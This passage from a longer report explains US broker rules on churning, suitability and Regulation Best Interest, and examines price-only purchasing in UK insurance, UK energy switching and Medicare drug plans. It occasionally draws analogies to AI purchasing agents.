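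Calabro argued that Williams was a sophisticated investor who controlled his own account. Williams had a graduate degree in business administration, had taught statistics, and had once worked out the profit and loss on his trades. The SEC replied that this was simple arithmetic. Before he met Calabro, Williams had never traded options or bought shares with borrowed money, and he had never suggested or rejected a trade. He had also sent Calabro a note hoping that the "'short' gods" would turn in their favor, which the SEC took as further evidence that he did not understand the strategy. (Selling short is a way of betting that a share price will fall.)

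The SEC found that Calabro had controlled and churned the account, and barred him from the industry, but only after a detailed public examination of what Williams didn't understand. In 2018, FINRA proposed to drop the control requirement from the suitability rule, partly because it forced customers to admit, in effect, that they couldn't judge their broker's advice. FINRA also considered the requirement unnecessary, because it had come from fraud cases, where it helped establish who was responsible for the trading. Under the suitability rule, FINRA already established this by proving that the broker had recommended the trades. While the requirement stood, a broker who had plainly recommended far too many trades could still escape liability by arguing that the client was capable of refusing them.

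Regulators still consider a client's experience and aims when they decide how much trading is excessive for that client, so dropping the control requirement need not be unfair to a broker whose client is an expert and enjoys trading. FINRA also expected the change to create little extra work for firms, since it understood that they already checked for excessive trading without asking who controlled the account.

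The SEC approved the change, which took effect on June 30, 2020, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-18* (2020). Brokers had to start complying with Regulation Best Interest the same day. That regulation has its own test for a series of recommendations, which also has no control requirement. To avoid duplication, FINRA exempted recommendations under the regulation from Rule 2111, so the regulation's test now applies to most households. The older wording is still on FINRA's website in *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012), a set of questions and answers that limits the duty to brokers with "actual or de facto control". Control is still an element of churning as fraud.

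The old requirement would have favored operators of purchasing agents, who could have argued that users were in control because they approve each purchase.

### What the numbers miss

The turnover rate doesn't account for the cost of trades. Brown compares two accounts that both turn over four times a year. Trading would cost 1.6% of the account at the rates large institutions paid and 12% at a typical household rate. The turnover rate also counts only purchases, so a broker who sells options and lets them expire can earn commissions all year with a turnover rate of zero.

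Brown tested the measure on 23 churning cases from the 1980s and early 1990s. The broker was penalized in 21 of them. Eight of the accounts had turnover rates below 6. Differences in turnover explained only about half of the variation in commission costs, and the rest came from what brokers charged per trade. The sample contains only accounts whose owners had complained, so it shows that the marker of 6 misses many bad accounts but not how often it would flag a harmless one.

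The cost-to-equity ratio accounts for what trades cost, but it is an average over the whole account. McCann gives the example of a client with equal amounts in 26 shares, whose broker keeps 25 and replaces the 26th every week. The turnover rate is 2, and if costs come to 10% of the account, neither figure reaches the usual markers. Yet the portfolio is almost the same at the end of the year as at the start, so the trading had no reasonable chance of earning back its cost.

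McCann proposes instead comparing the new portfolio with the one the client already had, much as the replacement rules compare a new annuity with the old one. In one of his examples, a broker sells General Motors and IBM and buys Ford and Dell, at a cost of 10%. The two portfolios tend to rise and fall together, and McCann calculates a 22% chance that the new one will do better by enough to cover the cost. This comparison is a more sensible test than whether the account made money. But it depends on estimates of future returns that experts for each side can dispute, and a broker can improve the odds of a big gain by choosing riskier shares. A regulator would still have to ask whether the client could bear the risk.

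Averaging over time also hides heavy trading. Mihara's account had a turnover rate of 9.3 in 1971, 3.36 in 1972, and almost no trading in the first half of 1973. An expert witness testified that this pattern was typical of churning, because the broker collects large commissions early and then slows down. Over the whole period, the account turned over about five and a half times a year, which is below the marker the case is famous for.

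A broker who knows the markers can also aim just below them. If the broker in the opening example had stopped after 29 calls instead of 35, the turnover rate would have been 5.8 and the cost-to-equity ratio 19.9%. The client would have saved about $2,000 but still needed a return of almost 20% to break even. Expensive products make this easier. Brown mentions mutual funds with sales charges of up to 8%, so replacing a portfolio of them twice in a year could cost 16%, with a turnover rate of only 2. Regulators can still call such trading excessive, as the lower figures in *Simpson* and *Cody* show. But a firm's computer may never flag the account if it checks only for the standard numbers.

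The acceptable level of trading depends on the client's aims, so a broker can also try to justify heavy trading by changing the aims recorded in the client's file. Calabro filled in Williams's account form himself, listing "Speculation" as the first objective and the risk tolerance as "Aggressive". Williams testified that this was "absolutely wrong" and that those fields were blank when he signed the form. The SEC refused to treat the form as conclusive and looked instead at Williams's age, retirement and previous investments. Another form, which Calabro completed after his supervisors noticed the volume of trades, gave the expected frequency as three to six trades a month, but he made at least 30 in each of the three months from April 2009.

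## How did the test move from "suitable" to "best interest", and why is it not the lowest price?

Suitability depends on what the broker knows about the customer, which is why Ralph Calabro could point to the word "Speculation" on a retired professor's account form. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, began in 1939 with a set of Rules of Fair Practice, which included the first suitability rule for American brokers. A broker needed reasonable grounds for believing that a recommendation suited the customer, based on whatever the customer had disclosed about holdings, finances and needs. Brokers who asked no questions had few facts to consider, so they were hard to fault. NASD didn't require them to make reasonable efforts to ask until the early 1990s.

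FINRA's Rule 2111 replaced the NASD rule in July 2012. The old rule's list of customer facts covered other holdings, financial situation and needs, tax status and investment objectives. According to FINRA's guidance, the new rule added age, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. Besides limiting excessive trading, Rule 2111 sets two tests that each recommendation must pass.

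### Two tests for one recommendation

Under the reasonable-basis test, a broker must research a product enough to understand its risks and rewards, and must reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule, even if the product happens to suit the customer.

For example, some funds aim to return twice the change in a share index each day, but not over longer periods. Suppose the index falls 10% on Monday and rises 11.1% on Tuesday, which brings it back to where it started. The fund falls 20% and then rises 22.2%, so a customer who put in $100 has about $97.78. A broker who assumes that the fund returns twice the index over a year has no reasonable basis for recommending it to anyone, even though a day trader may have good reasons to buy it. Approval by a committee at the firm doesn't by itself give the broker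 that basis. Brokers may generally rely on a fair explanation from their firm, but FINRA expects them to inquire further if they are still unsure about the risks.

A product passes the customer-specific test if it fits the particular customer, judged by the customer profile. The profile includes liquidity needs, meaning how quickly the customer may have to turn investments into cash without a large loss. A 35-year-old saving for retirement has a time horizon of 30 years, but may still need cash next spring for a new roof. The profile also includes risk tolerance, which covers both the ability and the willingness to lose money. A millionaire who could easily afford to lose $50,000 may be unwilling to risk it.

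Brokers must also consider anything else the customer tells them in connection with the recommendation, such as a plan to open a restaurant. If a customer names conflicting objectives, such as safety and speculation, the firm has to find out what the customer means. A customer may have a cautious account and an adventurous one, but the firm can't use the risk tolerance recorded for the adventurous account to justify a recommendation for the cautious one.

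### When the customer won't say

A broker can usually do enough diligence by asking the customer and relying on the answers, unless the questions were confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity, or something else suggests that the answers are wrong.

Some customers refuse to answer questions, most often about money they keep elsewhere. Suppose a customer with $60,000 to invest won't discuss other savings, and the broker is considering shares in a private company that the customer couldn't sell for five years. The shares may be reasonable if the $60,000 is a twentieth of the customer's wealth, but they are a terrible idea if it is everything the customer owns. The broker may not assume that the customer has other wealth. In a 2003 decision that FINRA cites, the SEC held that a broker in this position must rely on the "concrete information" the customer did supply,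 not on "guesswork".

The broker may still recommend something without the missing fact if the known facts give a reasonable basis for it. For example, whether a fund that the customer can sell on any day is suitable depends much less on their other savings. A firm can also decide not to ask for a fact if it documents why the fact is irrelevant. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the newer best interest standard, covered in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Issues New Reg BI Guidance* (April 2023), is a little stricter. Under it, brokers should generally not recommend anything until they have sufficient information. They should also update the customer's profile when they have reason to think it has changed, for example after a divorce or the birth of a child.

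A purchasing agent faces the same choice whenever an instruction leaves something out. The agent in the phone example didn't know how good the signal was in the room where one of the adults worked, and assumed that it didn't matter.

### Trades the customer never heard about

All these duties begin when a broker makes a recommendation. Neither FINRA nor the SEC has defined "recommendation" in its rules, because both think that what counts as one depends on the circumstances. They ask whether a customer could reasonably take the message as a "call to action". The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

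A broker who buys shares for a customer without mentioning it has not recommended them in the ordinary sense of the word. FINRA and the SEC treat such a trade as an implicit recommendation. Otherwise, brokers could have avoided the suitability rule by trading without consulting the customer. FINRA cites two SEC decisions, *Kettler* (1992), which applied the idea to accounts where the customer had given the broker discretion to trade, and *Pinchas* (1999), which applied it to trades the customer had not specifically authorized. By the same reasoning, an AI purchasing agent that reorders printer ink on its own has implicitly recommended the ink.

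Under Rule 2111, a broker makes a recommendation by explicitly advising a customer to keep a holding, but not by staying silent. Regulation Best Interest goes further when a broker has agreed to monitor an account. If the broker reviews the account and suggests no change, the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release that adopted and explained the rule, treats the silence as a recommendation to hold.

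### From "consistent with" to "in" the customer's best interest

The phrase "best interest" appeared in case law well before it appeared in a rule. Many decisions under the suitability rule held that a broker's recommendations must be "consistent with his customers' best interests", which FINRA reads as a ban on brokers putting their own interests first. In one of FINRA's examples, a broker recommended that customers buy promissory notes that funded his own business. In another, a broker tried to keep his job by recommending new share issues that his firm was pushing.

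The SEC thought this was too weak. Rule 2111 didn't contain the words "best interest", and a recommendation "consistent with" someone's best interest might meet a lower standard than one that is in it. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, also told the SEC that FINRA had rarely enforced the duty to do what was best for the customer, except in narrow disputes such as which class of a fund's shares to recommend.

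Congress gave the SEC power to raise the standard in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2011 the SEC's staff recommended a single fiduciary standard for brokers and investment advisers. The commission chose a separate rule for brokers instead, because it worried that firms under a full fiduciary duty would stop offering accounts that charge by the trade, which can be cheaper for someone who buys an investment and keeps it for years. It proposed Regulation Best Interest in April 2018, received more than 6,000 comment letters, and adopted the rule in June 2019. Brokers had to comply a year later.

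The regulation protects retail customers, meaning people who use the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It replaced Rule 2111 for the recommendations it covers, so Rule 2111 now matters mainly for institutions and businesses. FINRA's older guidance is still useful background for households because both rules list the same facts in the customer profile.

### The four obligations

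eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the online text of the federal rule, sets out four obligations that brokers must meet to satisfy the best interest standard. In the first section, a retired teacher was choosing between a fund that cost $200 a year and a similar one that cost $1,200 and paid the broker a commission. That example shows what each obligation adds.

Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must tell the teacher certain things in writing by the time he makes the recommendation. These include that he is acting as a broker, what she will pay, and any important limits on what he can recommend. He must also disclose the material facts about his conflicts of interest, including the commission.

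Under the care obligation, the broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what he recommends. He must have reasonable grounds for thinking that what he recommends could be best for some retail customers, and that it is in the teacher's best interest, given her profile. The obligation also contains the current limit on excessive trading.

The conflict of interest obligation falls on the firm, which must have written policies to identify every conflict and either disclose or eliminate it. When a conflict gives an individual broker a reason to put himself or the firm ahead of the customer, the firm must reduce that incentive as well as disclose the conflict, perhaps by paying its brokers the same whichever fund they sell. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that depend on selling particular securities within a limited period.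 If it sells only its own funds, it must also prevent that restriction from leading brokers to put the firm ahead of the customer.

The compliance obligation requires the firm to have written policies for following the whole regulation, and to enforce them.

A firm or broker who fails any of the four obligations has broken the rule, and the customer can't waive the protection. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the broker meant harm, because the definition of a conflict covers interests that might sway a broker "consciously or unconsciously". But the rule judges advice by what the broker could reasonably have known at the time. It also creates no general duty to watch the account afterwards, unlike an investment adviser's fiduciary duty.

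The duty to reduce conflicts, as opposed to disclosing them, would transfer badly to purchasing agents because it is mainly about the incentives of individual employees. A purchasing agent has no salary or commission, and any merchant fee goes to the operator. If the rule were copied word for word, the operator could deal with that fee largely by disclosing it, though the care obligation would still apply to what the agent recommended.

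### Comparing the alternatives

A broker can't know whether a fund is in the teacher's best interest without some idea of what else she could buy. The SEC calls comparing reasonably available alternatives an "inherent aspect" of best interest advice. Under the suitability rule, brokers had to compare alternatives only in certain cases, such as choosing between share classes of a fund or recommending a complex product. The regulation's text doesn't mention this comparison. It comes from the SEC's release, and much of the practical detail comes from the staff bulletin, which has no legal force.

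The SEC's staff want the comparison to start before the broker has a product in mind. The broker begins with the types of investment that could meet the customer's objective, removes those that don't fit the profile, and compares the risks, rewards and costs of the rest. For the teacher, that means comparing different kinds of moderate-risk investment. A broker who picks one fund and then compares its share classes has started too late. The alternatives needn't match exactly. If the broker prefers a product for a special feature, such as a tax advantage, he should check whether a cheaper or safer one offers something similar.

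Brokers don't have to examine every product or find the single best one, provided the firm has a reasonable process for narrowing the field. No broker could know every product well; Morgan Stanley told the SEC that it offered about 300 mutual funds in the large-company category alone. Brokers also generally don't have to look outside their firm. The teacher's broker can ignore a cheaper fund that only a competitor sells, and the teacher may never learn that it exists, just as a Muse user may never see a cheaper kettle on Amazon.

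However, even if a firm sells few products, its broker must recommend nothing, rather than the least bad option, when none of them is in the customer's best interest. This rule is demanding for someone who earns a commission. It also makes "none of these" a legitimate search result, which a shopping tool designed to complete purchases might never return.

Firms don't have to document each comparison, but the SEC's staff warn that they may find it hard to prove compliance without records. The warning matters most when a recommendation looks odd for the customer or pays the broker unusually well.

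### Why cost always counts

Under FINRA's suitability guidance, a broker need not recommend the "least expensive" investment, as long as the recommendation is suitable and the broker isn't putting his own interest first. Regulation Best Interest doesn't require the least expensive investment either, but it does require brokers to consider cost. The 2018 proposal required them to understand "risks and rewards", and the SEC added "costs" to the final text so that nobody could treat them as optional.

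Its main reason was that cost affects the return on every investment, while other factors matter only for some products. Cost is also easier to predict than most of what a broker has to weigh. Nobody knows which of the teacher's two funds will do better next year, but one of them will certainly charge her $1,000 more. Investors who took part in the SEC's roundtables and tests of a new disclosure form also rated the section on fees and costs as the most important for choosing an account.

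The SEC's staff define cost to include commissions, yearly fees, taxes and exit charges over the time the customer expects to hold the investment. A broker therefore has to consider more than the costs printed on the trade confirmation.

### Why the cheapest product isn't always the right one

The simplest reason the test is not the lowest price is that a cheap product can be wrong for the customer. Suppose a couple have $50,000 that they will need in eight months for a house deposit. A share index fund charges 0.03% a year, or about $10 over the eight months. A money market fund, which holds very safe short-term loans, charges 0.4%, or about $133. The share fund is $123 cheaper, but a 20% fall in the market would cost the couple $10,000 just before they had to pay the deposit. A broker who recommended the share fund because of its price would fail the customer-specific test.

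A broker also often can't tell which product is cheapest without knowing what the customer plans to do. FINRA hints at this in its guidance with the phrase "however 'least expensive' may be quantified". If a customer invests $100,000, a broker might charge a single commission of 2%, while an investment adviser charges 1% a year. In the first year, the adviser costs $1,000 and the broker $2,000. They cost the same after two years, and after ten years the adviser has cost about $10,000, ignoring growth. A customer who wants to buy one fund and leave it alone should probably pay the commission, while one who needs regular advice may do better with the yearly fee.

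Another reason came from fund companies and brokers, who told the SEC that too much emphasis on cost would discourage firms from offering products that are expensive but useful to some customers. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. A guaranteed income for life costs more than a plain fund because the insurer takes on a risk that the customer would otherwise bear. The SEC compared the treatment of cost with a broker's older duty of "best execution", which requires the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's trade. Price is only one of those terms, so the lowest cost isn't always the best result.

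A lowest-price rule would also let brokers end their analysis too early. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends the cheapest product without considering anything but price violates the care obligation, as does one who ignores cost. The purchasing agent that chose the $85 phone contract would have no defense under this rule, even though it did exactly what the household asked.

A broker could always cite some other factor to justify the expensive product, such as the fund company's reputation or the quality of its service. Industry groups asked the SEC to recognize these factors, and it agreed that brokers should take them into account. The protection is therefore strongest when products are nearly the same. If the teacher's two funds differ only in cost, the broker has no legitimate reason to choose the expensive one. The more the products differ, the more the outcome depends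 on the broker's judgment and on whether anyone checks it.

### A standard without a definition

Many people who wrote to the SEC wanted it to define "best interest". Some feared the rule would be "suitability-plus", the old standard with a few additions. Members of Congress led by Maxine Waters, then the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, complained that the proposal didn't adequately explain what would change for brokers. Several commenters wanted brokers to recommend the best product available. Others, including a majority of the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee, pointed out that there is often no single best product.

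The SEC declined to define "best interest" in the rule. It argued that what is best for one customer may be wrong for another, and that the four obligations already explain what the term requires. It added that the investment adviser's fiduciary duty has no fixed definition of the term either and has worked well for decades.

The second argument is partly circular. A broker must meet the care obligation to act in the customer's best interest, and must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest to meet the care obligation. The standard gets its real content from requiring the broker to first learn about the customer, understand the product, consider the cost and compare alternatives. A regulator can check whether the broker did those things, but it is much harder to check whether the broker then weighed them properly, and the SEC conceded that it was difficult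 to draw bright lines. The critics didn't offer a definition that would solve this, however. Any formula precise enough to apply mechanically, such as the lowest cost, would lead to the wrong fund for the couple saving for a house.

Critics had a better case on the wording about brokers' own interests. Dodd-Frank had allowed the SEC to require brokers to advise "without regard to" their own financial interest. The SEC instead barred them from placing their interest "ahead" of the customer's, because it feared that firms would read the stricter phrase as a ban on all conflicts, including commissions. Consumer groups replied that this lets brokers serve themselves as long as they don't put themselves first. Choosing the fund that pays the broker more is harmless if the alternatives are equally good for the customer, but funds are rarely identical, and the broker who earns the commission also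 decides whether they are close enough.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

Britain took a different approach with the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty applies alongside the UK's suitability rules for advisers.

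The main difference is that the Consumer Duty applies even without a recommendation. A bank that sells savings accounts online without giving advice still has to meet it, and must keep checking how customers fare after they buy. Britain also regulates price more directly. A firm must be able to show that what customers pay is reasonable compared with the benefits they get, which the regulator calls fair value. An expensive product can still pass if it gives customers enough in return, so this isn't a lowest-price rule either. But it makes the company that designs the product responsible for poor value, whereas Regulation Best Interest puts the burden on the broker who recommends it.

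### Retirement advice

The US Labor Department has tried for years to impose a stricter standard on advice about retirement savings. It enforces ERISA, the 1974 law on workplace pensions and benefits, which imposes a demanding fiduciary duty on anyone who counts as giving investment advice. Under a five-part test from 1975, advisers count only if they give investment advice for a fee, do so regularly, have a mutual understanding with the client, expect the advice to be a primary basis for the client's decisions, and tailor it to the client's needs.

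The word "regularly" excludes some of the most important advice people get. A worker who retires with $300,000 in a workplace plan may ask a broker only once whether to move it into an individual retirement account. The Department of Labor finalized a broad rule in 2016 that would have covered many more brokers and insurance agents, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, as 401(k) Specialist's *DOL Lets Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule Die in Court* recounts. The department issued a narrower rule in 2024, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and later vacated it.

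On March 18, 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) removed the 2024 rule from the federal code and restored the five-part test. The removal took effect on April 20, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026), a July update from the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes the same position. The department has no plans for a new rule. Daniel Aronowitz, the official in charge, said the 2024 version had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the customer, and that the SEC and the states already regulate these brokers and agents.

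The retiring worker's protection therefore depends on who gives the advice. If a broker recommends the move, Regulation Best Interest applies, because the SEC wrote it to cover transfers out of workplace plans. If an insurance agent recommends putting the same $300,000 into a fixed annuity, state annuity rules apply instead.

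## What goes wrong when a purchase is chosen on price alone?

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker may not recommend a product just because it is the cheapest. Most household purchases have no such rule. For about twenty years people have ranked complicated products by headline price, first on comparison sites and later through software that also switched providers for them. British insurance, British energy and American drug plans show what can go wrong.

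A price ranking can leave out something the buyer cares about, such as the phone signal in the earlier example, or a future cost, such as that contract's $400 in exit fees. Sellers can also respond to the ranking by cutting whatever it doesn't measure. This is the hardest problem for buyers to defend against, because they can spot a missing feature or an extra fee by reading the small print, but they can't buy a feature that every seller has dropped.

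### Insurance comparison sites

A visitor to a British comparison site answers one set of questions and gets quotes from many insurers, ranked mainly by price. The insurer pays the site a fee if the visitor buys. In 2013 these sites accounted for about a third of the 26.6 million motor policies sold.

Between December 2013 and April 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined 14 price comparison websites, which handled over 90% of the general insurance bought through such sites. Its staff followed sample quotes through to the insurers' own pages, and researchers interviewed 50 shoppers in depth. *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (FCA, 2014) reports that shoppers focused on price, and that some thought cover was much the same whatever they paid. Some also believed the site had chosen the best policy for their needs, because it had asked so many personal questions.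 Some sites offered to have the "top provider" contact the customer, but this was just the cheapest provider.

Later costs were also hard to see. An excess is the part of a claim that the customer has to pay. Sites often showed a single excess for home insurance even though the excess for a leak or subsidence was higher. Suppose one policy costs £150 a year and another costs £170, and both show an excess of £100, but the cheaper one has a £500 excess for leaks. A single leak would cost the customer £400 more under the cheaper policy, which is equal to 20 years of savings on the premium.

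Insurers had also been removing features from their basic policies to rank higher. The FCA concluded that the sites' focus on price made this worse. But it had seen the same practice across the general insurance market, and it didn't measure how much cover customers had lost.

The Competition and Markets Authority looked for evidence of this "hollowing out" in 2017. According to Fairer Finance (2017), a consumer group, the authority compared the claims of people who bought directly from insurers with those of people who used comparison sites, and found no significant difference. Fairer Finance objected that insurers had reduced the cover in both kinds of policy. The objection is sound, because if an insurer cuts the same feature from everything it sells, a comparison of sales channels will show no difference.

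Tracking policies over time is more informative. The ratings firm Defaqto found that the share of travel policies covering the failure of an airline fell from 51% in 2019 to 12% in 2024. Travelers still wanted this cover, which rose from 17th to 7th between 2021 and 2023 in Defaqto's survey of the features people wanted. *Regulation of the Consumer Insurance Market*, evidence that the consumer organization Which? gave to a House of Lords committee in 2026, reports both findings. However, the pandemic made airlines riskier to insure, and comparison sites sell only about 26% of travel insurance, so price rankings probably don't explain the whole decline.

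The industry disagrees about who is to blame. Thomas (2026), in *Comparison sites dominant channel but AI ‘climbing up the charts’*, reports that insurance brokers, who compete with the sites, told the committee that insurers "strip out cover" to suit the sites. The sites' trade body, the Digital Comparison Association, accepts that "hollowed out products" exist but blames a 2022 FCA rule, which requires home and motor insurers to charge renewing customers no more than new ones for the same product. In its *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*, the association argues that insurers responded by selling many slightly different tiers of cover. It adds that the sites can't compare insurers on how they treat claims, because insurers don't release enough data.

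Claims data don't show whether price rankings lead to more rejected claims. In 2024 insurers accepted 99% of motor claims, 80% on single-trip travel policies and 63% on buildings-only policies, according to the FCA's *Response to Which?'s super-complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025). Comparison sites account for a much larger share of motor insurance than of home or travel insurance, so if price rankings were the main cause of rejected claims, motor insurance should have the lowest acceptance rate. Motor insurance is also a simpler product, so the comparison is rough. The FCA calls the causal links between how people buy insurance and how their claims turn out "unclear". Insurers have reduced the cover in some policies, and price rankings give them a reason to, but nobody has separated the effect of rankings from other causes.

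### Energy auto-switching

Households get the same gas and electricity from any supplier, so these seem ideal for ranking by price. From about 2016, British auto-switching services such as Flipper and Look After My Bills repeatedly searched for cheaper tariffs and moved their customers to them, mainly to lower each household's estimated annual bill. Which?'s *Is energy autoswitching right for you* (2020) warned that customers wouldn't necessarily get the cheapest deal or a supplier with good service. Only 2% of people who switched supplier used one of these services.

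The most important attribute was whether the supplier would survive. A small supplier could reach the top of a price table by offering a fixed tariff for a year without buying enough gas in advance. It made money if wholesale prices fell and lost money on every customer if they rose. Earlier failures had been a warning. Which?'s *Failed energy firms leave customers facing higher bills and missing refunds* (2019) reports that ten suppliers had failed in the two years to April 2019 and that more than 800,000 customers had moved to new ones, some with higher bills or missing refunds.

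Wholesale gas prices soared in 2021. MoneySavingExpert (2021) counted about two million households whose suppliers had failed between the start of September and early November. Bulb, which had 1.6 million household customers, went into special administration on November 24, according to Ofgem's *How you’re protected when energy firms collapse*. The switching service Flipper had already closed in September. It blamed supplier failures and the disappearance of cheap tariffs, and said the failures had affected 18,000 of its customers, Utility Week reported. Flipper charged its customers a membership fee, so it had less reason than a commission-funded service to favor particular suppliers, but it still placed thousands of people with firms that collapsed.

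Ofgem, the energy regulator, kept these households supplied by moving them to other companies, but the households lost their cheap tariffs. The price tables had omitted this future cost. Suppose a household could fix its bill for a year at £960 with a small supplier or £1,020 with a large one. It chooses the small one, which fails after six months, and its new supplier charges £1,277 a year, the regulated maximum for a typical household that winter. If the household uses energy evenly through the year, it pays about £1,118, nearly £100 more than the large supplier would have charged.

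Other households also paid, because Ofgem let the companies that took over the customers recover much of the extra cost through network charges, which are part of everyone's bill. In June 2022 the National Audit Office put the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 a household, excluding Bulb. The main causes were gas prices and a regulator that had let suppliers start up with little capital. Auto-switching services were too small to have caused this.

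Because of the safety net, a risky supplier could still be a reasonable choice for an individual customer, who kept the savings while the supplier lasted and shared the cost of its failure with the whole country. A suitability test wouldn't detect this problem, because it covers only the interests of the customer who gets the advice.

It would also have been hard to tell which suppliers were safe. One loveMONEY writer accepted a recommendation from an auto-switcher called WeFlip to leave Zebra for Tonik, for a promised saving of £127. Tonik failed within months, though the writer found the move to another supplier straightforward. Zebra also failed, in November 2021.

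### Medicare drug plans

Older Americans can buy prescription drug insurance from private companies through Medicare Part D. Each plan has a premium, which the buyer knows in advance, and out-of-pocket costs, which depend on the drugs the buyer takes. A plan with a low premium may be expensive for someone whose drugs it covers poorly.

*Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) used pharmacy records for 477,393 people to calculate what each would have paid under every stand-alone drug plan available locally. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest plan for them, counting premiums and out-of-pocket costs. On average, people could have saved 30.9% of their total spending. Some might have paid extra for protection against an expensive year, but the typical buyer could have saved 23.3% without taking on more risk.

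Abaluck and Gruber then estimated how much weight buyers gave to each kind of cost. In simplified form, their model is:

Appeal of a plan = (*a* × premium) + (*b* × out-of-pocket costs) + other features

A dollar is a dollar, so *a* and *b* should be equal. In the version with the most controls, *a* was −0.52 per $100 and *b* was −0.097, which means buyers gave premiums more than five times as much weight. This example uses a ratio of exactly five:

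| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $300 | $450 |
| Expected out-of-pocket costs | $900 | $600 |
| True total | $1,200 | $1,050 |
| Total as the buyer weighs it | $480 | $570 |

The buyer picks plan A and so can expect to pay $150 more than necessary. Many buyers also paid little attention to their own circumstances. At the time, most plans had a gap in coverage, known as the "donut hole", for people whose drug spending reached a certain level. About 10% of people with low spending bought extra cover for the gap, roughly the same share as among people with high spending, although those with low spending were unlikely to need it.

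Some insurers may have exploited buyers' attention to premiums by setting them low in 2006 and raising them once people had joined. When Abaluck and Gruber repeated the calculation with 2007 premiums, the average possible saving fell from 30.9% to 25%, so some of the apparent bargains were temporary. *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) found that the savings people missed grew over time, mainly because the plans changed. This is consistent with insurers adapting to how people chose, but doesn't prove that they did so deliberately.

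Other economists dispute how badly people chose. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, found that 79% of decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic consumer theory. The test is lenient, since a buyer who pays extra for a familiar brand can still pass it. But the finding exposes a weakness in using lowest total cost as a benchmark, because some people who seem to overpay may be getting better service that the data don't record.

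### A trial of algorithmic recommendations

If people give premiums too much weight, software that adds up all the costs should help. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) tested this in late 2016 with patients of a large medical group in California. Of the 29,451 people invited, 1,185 joined and were randomly assigned to three groups. The control group got a reminder to review their plans and links to public advice. The second group could use a tool that listed each plan's estimated total cost, based on the patient's own prescriptions, next to Medicare's star rating for quality. The third got the same tool with a score for each plan, combining cost and stars, and a label recommending the top three.

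In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Access to the recommendations raised that share by 8 percentage points, and expected costs fell by $94 more than in the control group. The tool without recommendations raised switching by 1 point and had about half the effect on costs, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. People with recommendations were also more likely to spend over an hour choosing, so the advice didn't simply replace their own thinking.

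These savings are estimates based on the drugs people were already taking. Patients had to enter any drug they might need later for the tool to include it. The volunteers were also wealthier and more comfortable with technology than most people on Medicare, and the patients likely to respond most to the advice were the least likely to sign up. *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), suggests that a wide rollout could save as much as $680 million, but people who don't use the tool won't save anything.

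The recommendations also changed what people valued. The published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), estimates that buyers who took in the advice would pay 37% less for an extra quality star than buyers who had only the information. Whoever sets the weights in a score can therefore influence what buyers want as well as what they know. The trial couldn't show how insurers would respond, since no insurer would redesign a plan for 1,185 people. If millions of buyers followed the same score, insurers would have good reason to look for cheap ways to raise it.

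### The case for following price

Price is a good guide for standardized goods. Apart from price, two shops selling the same model of kettle differ only in delivery, returns and reliability, and a buyer who chooses the cheaper one from a reputable shop will rarely regret it. Comparison is harder when quality varies and nobody publishes it. *Digital comparison tools summary of final report* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2017) found that comparison sites worked best for car insurance and worst for broadband, where they couldn't get the actual speeds.

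A low price can also be the right priority for complicated products. The Digital Comparison Association argues that many people who buy cheaper insurance knowingly give up some cover to get a premium they can afford. The comparison sites it represents profit from such sales, but the point is fair, since a basic travel policy that pays for hospital treatment is much better than no policy. It is less clear how many buyers know what they are giving up. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 32% of policyholders said they tended to choose the cheapest option instead of comparing cover, and this group was especially likely not to understand their policy documents.

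Staying with the same plan also costs money. Only about 10% of people with Medicare drug plans switch each year (Hodson and Bruine de Bruin, 2025, *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*). In 2009 just 5.2% had the cheapest plan for their needs, and the average overspend was $368 a year. Insurers can raise prices slightly each year without losing many customers. British home and motor insurers did much the same to loyal customers until the FCA's 2022 rule curbed the practice.

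If the warnings and delays in the replacement rules applied to every purchase, they would also protect companies that overcharge customers who never leave. In one program that Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe, pharmacy students gave 1,300 free consultations on drug plans. About 29% of the people they advised already had the cheapest plan. The rest were overpaying, and 39% of the total accepted help to switch while 33% declined. A rule that made switching harder would not have helped the people who declined, and it might have deterred some of those who accepted.

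## What does the enforcement record show?

Financial rules require firms to keep comparison forms, customer profiles and written reasons for their recommendations. In the main cases of the past decade, regulators based their findings on those records, often by showing that the firm had evidence of a problem and did not act on it. MetLife, Western International Securities and Schwab all settled without admitting or denying the findings or allegations against them, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

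### MetLife's annuity comparisons

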